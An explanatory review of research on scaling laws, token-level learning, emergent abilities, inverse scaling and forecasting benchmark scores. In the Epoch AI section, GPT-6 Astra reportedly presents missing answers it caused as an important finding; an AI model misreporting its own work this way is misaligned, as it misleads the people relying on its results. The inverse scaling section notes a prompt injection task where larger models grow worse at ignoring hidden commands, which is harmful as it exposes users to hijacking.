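The most extensive test so far suggests that the loss on individual tokens falls in steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a typical token stayed roughly level, dropped over a short stretch of training, and levelled off again. These drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, many early in training and progressively fewer later. Using only the distribution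 of those times and one standard shape for the drop, the researchers closely reconstructed how fast the average loss fell. The method worked whether they varied the length of training, the amount of text or the size of the model.

They also used the timings to give more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, which made its loss fall 11% faster. However, they had fitted each token with an S-shaped curve that allows for only one main drop, so we can learn little from their results about how many tokens improve in several stages.

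Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed that problem by splitting the loss on each example. They divided each change in the loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters, then grouped examples whose parts changed together. They tested this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. With the ordinary loss curves they could distinguish only the positions of the digits, but the split curves also showed when the model learned to carry. This would be expected if several quanta affect the loss on a single token, though the method was designed to look for breakthroughs.

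Other evidence counts against the assumption that usefulness must follow a power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language-model-style networks on random walks among about 8,000 randomly linked points. Each "text" was a path that moved from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour. These data contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one as network size or the amount of data increased. A power law fitted the results several times better than an exponential curve did. Power-law frequencies may therefore be one source of scaling laws, but they are not the only one.

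The two theories may also be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a broader model in which quanta dominate under some conditions and the approximation of a surface under others. It suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further than either theory and predicted the data exponent for particular collections of text. Their explanation is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. The correlation between two tokens n places apart fades as 1/n^β, while the random noise in measuring it from P tokens of text shrinks as 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as 1/n^γ when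 the model can look n tokens back, the loss above the floor should fall as

1/P^(γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the measured γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the model's useful reach by a factor of 3.7 and cut the loss above the floor by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both exponents matched the loss curves of trained models with no adjustment to the formula. But estimating γ required trained models, and the models' useful reach was only a few tens of tokens. Nobody yet knows whether the formula holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

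### What happens to individual tokens

Average loss can fall even when the loss on many individual tokens stays flat or rises. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained a model with about a billion parameters on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical text and tracked its loss on about 320,000 test tokens. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of them. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. These shares come from extra training on specialised text, so they may not hold for ordinary pretraining.

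*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) found the same mixture in the pretraining of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Most of the tokens that had stopped improving were punctuation and words such as prepositions. Other tokens got worse during training. For the tokens that were getting worse in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss in larger models first rose and then fell. Extending the small model's trend for those tokens would have given the wrong direction, even though the average loss fell steadily in all these models.

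The average is also a skewed measure of what a model can do. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that penalties close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from much harder tokens. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, point out that the average counts every token equally, although some matter much more than others for a given task. They found that some publicly available models with the same average loss got different scores on the same tests.

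### Where the argument stops working

An average is easy to forecast only if the population behind it stays the same. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 on ordinary prose and 1.0 on computer code. On a test set that is 90% prose, its average loss is 1.90. If the share of prose falls to 70%, the average drops to 1.70, although the model hasn't changed. A tenfold increase in training compute can lower the loss by less than this difference of 0.2. Changing the data can also change how quickly loss falls with scale. Bahri and colleagues found that switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs strongly affected the exponent that describes this rate.

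Averaging does not guarantee a regular trend. In the quantization model, the loss falls smoothly only because the frequencies of the quanta decline smoothly from the most common to the rarest. If a thousand quanta were equally common, a model might learn them all at about the same scale, and the average loss would drop suddenly. Real curves can also bend for reasons that nobody has identified. The largest Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues tested did not fit the curve for the six smaller ones, and they left it out when they measured the exponent.

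The argument also applies to some measures of behaviour. How often a model flatters its users is an average over conversations, so it may be quite steady while the users and the training method stay the same. But a single change in post-training can alter the model's replies in all those conversations at once, as in the correlated case in the worked example. Sampling more conversations before the change would not help anyone foresee it.

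Rare harmful acts are a different problem because they hardly affect the average. Suppose a new model's penalty is 10 lower than expected on one token in a million, all of them in instructions for making a weapon. Its average loss would then be only 0.00001 lower than forecast. Even Delphi's margin of 0.2% is 0.004 on a loss of about 2, which is 400 times as large, so the difference would go unnoticed. Developers have to examine a model's replies directly to find out how often it will do something rare and harmful.

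## Why are specific capabilities harder to predict from scale?

Developers can learn little from a good loss forecast about whether a new model will pass a particular test. Most tests convert a model's probabilities into scores, and this conversion can hide steady progress or make it look erratic. That explains many of the surprising results in the early literature, but not all. Some models seem to learn a task only by luck, and on some tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones.

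### Emergence as first reported

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of sharp rises in performance like those Ganguli and colleagues had described in GPT-3 and Gopher. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models' near-chance scores would forecast no improvement.

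Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, scores jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. Some techniques also became useful only with scale. Getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematical word problem gave no advantage until models were trained with about 10²³ operations.

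A flat curve can also mislead experts about why a model fails. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's basic design might be the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same basic design as GPT-3.

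The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families, so developers can't assume that a new family will acquire an ability at the same size as an earlier one. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but a LaMDA model with 137 billion and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. In one early study, training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results with 11 billion.

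### Does the jump come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of metric. They started from the smooth fall in loss. A model with a penalty of L on the correct token gives that token a probability of e^(−L), which rises smoothly towards 1 as L falls.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model's chance of earning the point is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

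| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the average number of wrong tokens falls from five to one, but the chance of earning a point rises about 350-fold. On a test with 100 questions, a model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten, and its testers would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task.

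Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required an exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need changing to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With enough test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match.

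They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, where emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics they examined. More than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a full mark if the model's most probable option is correct and nothing otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, which makes it less likely that these two metrics dominate just because most tasks use them. When they switched LaMDA's multiple-choice results to the Brier score, which gives credit for probability on the right option, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of it, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

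Gaps between the model sizes tested can also make an improvement look more sudden than it was. PaLM began to succeed on the Word in Context benchmark somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and it may have improved gradually over that range.

These experiments are strong evidence that a score can jump even when the model improves gradually. They are less reassuring for forecasters, because the curves look smooth in hindsight and a user who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with one wrong digit. Exact match also turns a small error in predicted accuracy per token into a large error in the predicted score. If engineers expect an accuracy per token of between 0.93 and 0.97, their forecast runs from 48% to 74% for ten-token answers and from 3% to 22% for 50-token answers.

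Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument but thought it incomplete, because a lack of partial credit cannot explain a jump on a classification task, where the answer is a single choice. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. However, they could not tell from the falling loss at what size the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also doubted whether the 2023 paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

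### How multiple-choice tests lose the trend

Schaeffer returned to multiple-choice tests with a larger team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the calculation that produces a score. It has four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
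2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if that share is larger than any other option's.

The researchers tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the result of each step tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step doesn't change the order of the models, so it didn't affect the correlation, which was based on ranks. After the third step, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth step weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

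Prediction gets harder when the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small version of Wren, the imaginary model, gives the correct option a probability of 0.04 and the three wrong ones 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The remaining 0.92 goes to text that isn't among the options. The correct option has half of the four options' total of 0.08, so the small model gets the point. The full-size Wren doubles the probability of the correct option to 0.08, but it also raises one wrong option to 0.10, leaving the others at 0.01. The correct option's share drops to 40%, below the wrong option's 50%, and Wren loses the point. Its answer has gone from right to wrong even though its penalty on the correct option has fallen from 3.22 to 2.53, the kind of improvement that a scaling law might predict.

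Even knowing the correct option's share would not always be enough to predict whether Wren gets the point. If that share is 40%, Wren gets the point when the three wrong options have 20% each, but not when one of them has 60%.

Errors in a loss forecast partly cancel when developers average over many tokens, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities a model gives to wrong options do not. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model's answer may change on some questions and not others, depending on whether either option was close to being the most probable. A change on one question isn't necessarily offset by an opposite change on another.

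A smoother metric doesn't solve the problem, because a curve without jumps can still be hard to predict. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but it too depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. In the later study, it tracked computing power no better than the share in the third step did.

Forecasters could also try to model the wrong options. The probabilities that models assign to them tend to rise with computing power, as does the probability of the correct option. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. The study measured correlations only in models with up to 13 billion parameters. It explains why the link between compute and scores is weak, but doesn't show how large the resulting error would be in a forecast for a much bigger model.

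### Thresholds and luck

A model's loss may be a better guide than its size to when an ability appears. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar scores, even if they differ in size and amount of training text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that capabilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain threshold.

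If that is right, it would help explain why different model families acquire the same ability at different sizes. But a developer whose small models all have losses above the threshold still couldn't tell from those models' scores where it lies. Losses are also hard to compare between families, as Wei and colleagues point out, because the families are trained on different mixtures of text.

Random variation between training runs also makes capabilities harder to predict, and a better metric doesn't remove it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, includes splits between random seeds, like those Zhao and colleagues found, among the jumps that remain when continuous metrics are used. It also notes that performance across a population of models can still improve gradually.

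To see how both can be true, suppose that 10% of training runs learn a skill at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 3 billion and 90% at 10 billion. With a hundred runs at each size, the average score would climb steadily. A team with only one run at each size would see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on luck. In one case out of 20, the 3-billion-parameter model would have the skill and the 10-billion-parameter model would lack it. Even a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly could not have been sure which of the team's models would learn the skill.

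It is hard to say how much this matters for the largest models, because a single run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a company has little reason to repeat it with another random seed.

### When bigger models do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose training computation ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Eleven submissions won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

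People find most of the winning tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models have stronger expectations about how text should continue, and that these can override the instructions in front of them. They attribute other failures to three further causes:

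- *Imitation of bad patterns in the training text.* One task has the model draw a simple logical conclusion of a kind that people often get wrong.
- *An easier task that resembles the real one.* In a set of ordinary questions with "not" added, a model can go wrong by answering the original questions.
- *Misleading examples.* The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one happened to lose. The final bet breaks that pattern.

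All the winning entries used metrics based on the logarithm of the model's probabilities, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the decline. But most of them used the correct option's share of the probability, so the wrong options could still affect the result.

Later models reversed some of these trends. When Google tested PaLM, performance on several of the tasks was U-shaped, falling at first and recovering at the largest scale. The contest's prompt injection task measures whether a model ignores commands hidden in text it is supposed to process. Performance on that task showed the opposite pattern, improving with scale before getting worse. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results for only five of the tasks, and published an example in which GPT-4 still corrected a spelling mistake it should have copied.

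The contest showed that a trend in small models can reverse in larger ones. When performance followed a U shape, falling and then rising with scale, a developer who saw only the fall would have predicted a failure that a larger model didn't have. The results can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were searching for examples of it and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

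### How many tasks scale smoothly?

Lourie and colleagues estimated how common irregular trends are by re-examining 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related models' scores to their loss. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

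The text on which researchers measure loss can also change their conclusions. Researchers who compare models trained on different collections need a common validation text, because the models' losses on their own training data are not comparable. Lourie and colleagues examined models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, and their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. RedPajama looked like the better training collection when they plotted the scores against loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code.

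On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two collections of training data looked equally good with one validation text, but C4 looked much better with the other. A company that used such a graph to choose its training data could therefore make the wrong choice because of which validation text it used, a decision that seemed unimportant.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks used in two studies, one by Gadre and colleagues and one by Magnusson and colleagues, and found that the trends differed on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's study but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, which offered more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in Magnusson's study, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to show.

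The 39% figure is not an estimate for capabilities in general. Both sets of models came from existing projects, which Lourie and colleagues say may share biases that they missed, and the models they evaluated from the second set had at most a billion parameters. A test that gives flat or noisy results at that size may become informative for larger models. The figure also depends on which formula a trend must fit to count as predictable, since a sudden rise might fit an S-shaped curve. Existing data are enough to show that a smooth trend on one task does not guarantee a smooth trend on another, though Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties. Gadre and colleagues themselves had found clearer trends when they averaged over dozens of tests.

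### Jagged profiles

Averaging over tests helps forecast overall ability, but two models with the same average can be good at different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee broke the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

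A high score on the index doesn't guarantee success on work that benchmarks don't cover. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average.

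The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. But it was reliable enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated the work.

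In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that top the index, met the employee standard.

Like its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra performed unevenly on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields that include law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering. These tasks all come from one organisation, and models might do better or worse at another's work. Comparisons between companies also don't test a scaling law, because their models differ in data and post-training as well as scale.

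## Can developers predict benchmark scores before a training run?

Developers can predict some scores well. Researchers have forecast scores on several multiple-choice tests to within about two percentage points, using small models that took about 1% as much computing power as the planned ones. On other tests, the same method was off by about ten points. Most of the successful forecasts were for models that had not yet gone through post-training, and for tests on which small models already did better than chance.

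### GPT-4's programming scores

HumanEval is a set of problems in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python and software checks whether they work. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on part of it, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computing power. The company registered the forecast before training ended and used only information from before it began. The formula was

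average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is computing power, and α and k are constants. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to problems that a model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

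The method doesn't work for a problem that a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It gave no error figures for those groups.

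The forecast was therefore not a prediction of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%. It also couldn't test whether developers can foresee an emergent ability, because it excluded the problems where one was most likely to appear.

### From computing power to loss to score

Many later forecasts have two steps. Developers first predict the task loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers to a test's questions. They then convert the task loss into a score, using an S-shaped curve that starts near chance and levels off near a perfect score. Predicting the task loss first lets them use small models whose scores are still close to chance, because the task loss can improve before the score does.

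*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta fitted the first step to runs of up to 10²² operations and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. For the second step, it added older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more computing power than the small runs. The forecast slightly underestimated the final score on ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions. Meta showed the result for that test only. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it, and even a large error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score near the top of an S-shaped curve.

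Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a much fuller test in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training for each size. They used it to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, that had the same design and mixture of training text. Training the ladder took 3.2% as much computing power as training the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% as much as training the 13-billion-parameter model.

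They predicted the task loss, L, with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss. They then converted it with

accuracy = b − a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))),

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants fitted separately for each test. The constant k determines how much an error in the first step matters. With the published constants for MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, a task loss of 0.75 gives a score of 52% and a loss of 0.80 gives 48%. The curve for HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, is steeper. There, a loss of 0.65 gives 86% and a loss of 0.70 gives 78%, so the same error of 0.05 does twice as much damage.

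| Test | Subject | Error for 7B model (points) | Error for 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuations | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
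| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average errors were 3.8 and 4.2 points. Bhagia and colleagues had also left out two tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because their results were noisier.

### Can developers tell which forecasts will fail?

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign that developers could check before the expensive run. They measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten saved versions. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. But much of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.33.

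Scores on small tests are also harder to predict. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so chance typically shifts the score of a model that is right half the time by about two points. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the typical shift is about 0.4 points.

Some errors depended on which loss the researchers used, and they could not have known in advance which would work better. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead of the task loss would have reduced their errors on ARC-Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but increased their errors on MMLU and HellaSwag. A developer who chooses between the two losses after seeing the results will make the method look more accurate than it is.

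How well developers can predict scores also depends on the format of the questions. In their main experiments, Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the full text of each answer. Many tests instead list the options and ask for a letter, and models answer such questions at random until they have several billion parameters. To predict the large models' MMLU scores in that format, the researchers had to use results from the first 50% or so of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run and the first 25% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but developers could not have made them before training began.

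Predictions also became less accurate as the gap in scale between the ladder's models and the target model grew. The researchers used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, with 0.45% of the computing power needed to train that model. The predictions were still within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but the errors were larger overall.

### Averages and direct formulas

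Scores are easier to predict when they are averaged over several tests. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tests to within one percentage point, using experiments that took 1/20 of the computing power used to train the model. They could predict its loss with experiments that took only 1/300. This is unusually direct evidence that scores are harder to predict than loss, because the same researchers predicted both for the same model.

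Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tests from a collection of 46. They kept a test if at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance on it by ten points, which removed tests of abilities that had not yet appeared. They found scores on individual tests hard to predict, which fits the later finding that only 39% of the 46 followed a simple trend.

Researchers at Apple tried skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed the formula

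−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α,

after rescaling accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose that α is 0.2 and a small version of Wren, the imaginary model, scores 50%. A version with 6.7 times as much computing power should then score about 62%.

That factor of 6.7 was also the furthest that Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated. Their error averaged 2.0 points across 12 tests. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer. They fitted the formula only to runs that beat chance by at least five points.

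Krajewski and colleagues argue that a one-step formula is better because errors in a two-step forecast compound. Bhagia and colleagues had concluded the opposite because their one-step formula missed by more than 30 points on average. But that formula had seven constants to estimate and had to cover models trained on different amounts of text per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues' formula had two constants for each test, and they kept the amount of text per parameter fixed. They also extrapolated over a much shorter distance, so the two results don't show which approach is better in general.

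### Using other developers' models

A developer with few models of its own can learn from public ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. Three measures that combine the test scores therefore captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, which reflects general ability, captured nearly 80%. The other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

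Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, but some families gained more ability than others from the same amount. Ruan and colleagues used the three measures to predict scores on new tests. They fitted an S-shaped curve to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones.

The method predicted scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Curves based on computing power alone were much less accurate. When the researchers plotted dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps looked like steep but smooth rises. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents. They published their formulas in May 2024 and later found that those for the emergent tasks worked well on models released over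 the next few months, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

These results are impressive, but they mostly don't show that developers can predict scores before a training run. Ruan and colleagues needed a new model's scores on some tests to predict its score on another, so they could only make the prediction after the model was trained. A developer could estimate the three measures from computing power before training, but only by assuming that the new model would be as efficient as earlier ones in its family.

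### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Predicting benchmark scores from loss assumes that models with the same loss have similar abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of this assumption by comparing loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions, across more than 6,000 saved versions of models.

Changing the model's size or training settings had little or no effect on the relationship. Even replacing the transformer, the standard design for language models, with a very different design called Mamba made little difference. Changing the training text had a large effect, and even removing duplicates from one collection changed the relationship slightly. The researchers conclude that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will perform similarly on tests.

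In their work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues argue that a design with lower loss will also be more capable. They rely on what they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence", perplexity being another way to express loss. This correspondence would let a developer compare designs trained on the same text without predicting any particular score.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, not how many questions the models answered correctly. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. Their finding therefore supports the first step of a two-step forecast more than the second, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites some contrary evidence, an earlier finding that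 models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in their performance on tasks.

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) had also found that the training text matters. When models had trained on different text, their loss was a weak guide to how well they learned from a few examples. A developer who changes the mixture of training text should therefore refit the link between loss and benchmark scores as well as the scaling law for loss.

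### Learning from past training runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained on 144 public training runs, with scores on 66 tests at successive points in each run. For a new run, the network predicts later scores from the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

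After seeing the first 20% of a run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 points. An S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss had an error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network and the run's earlier scores, and the other 10% came from the token probabilities. The average probability gave no benefit, which suggests that averaging discards information about specific abilities.

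The network was much more useful on some tests than on others. Its error on HellaSwag was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for a forecaster who always guessed the test's average score in the training data. On BoolQ, its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the same method. The network still did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models with 1 billion or fewer.

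Hu and colleagues also used the network to predict which of two runs would finish with the higher score. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. Such predictions could help a company decide which run to stop early, but not whether to start one. All 66 tests involve choosing among fixed answers, so the results may not apply to tests that require writing programs or long solutions.

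### Why forecasts from pretraining fall short

People use models after post-training, often with tools and extra time to reason. In 2023, OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between base and post-trained models now depends on the task. Base models came close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but scored far below them on competition mathematics and on following detailed instructions.

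Developers can post-train the same base model in many ways, so the compute used to pretrain it doesn't determine a single benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of public models to estimate, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that 98% of post-trained models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was 83% for following instructions, 54% for competition mathematics and 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

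Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasted by fitting it to models from one period, usually three months, and checking it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary could still be far from the right score, because one that is much too high has all the models below it and misses the intended share by only two points. If the share is two points too low, at 96%, twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended. A second measure, which takes account of the distance between the boundary and the scores, was also stable on these four tests. Over all six tests, the share was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computing power.

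For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the boundary for mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data, while the boundary for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. A company that had relied on the early boundary would have badly underestimated what later models of that size could do in mathematics. The tests over time covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had used, so they don't show how well the boundary extrapolates to larger models.

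Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses when answering. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts to their formula and found that extra attempts helped more when a model had been trained with more computing power. When they predicted HumanEval scores for larger models or more attempts than they had used to fit the formula, their average error was 2.8 points. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly accounts for the amount of text a model receives with a question. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict the gain that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning.

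Forecasters can therefore allow for a known technique once they have measured its effect on existing models, but not for one that nobody has invented yet. Even a known technique may affect larger models differently. Meta found that finishing pretraining on GSM8K's practice problems raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

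Tools add further uncertainty. A better set-up nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on software problems, so even a perfect forecast of its score with the simple set-up would have been far too low for the better one.

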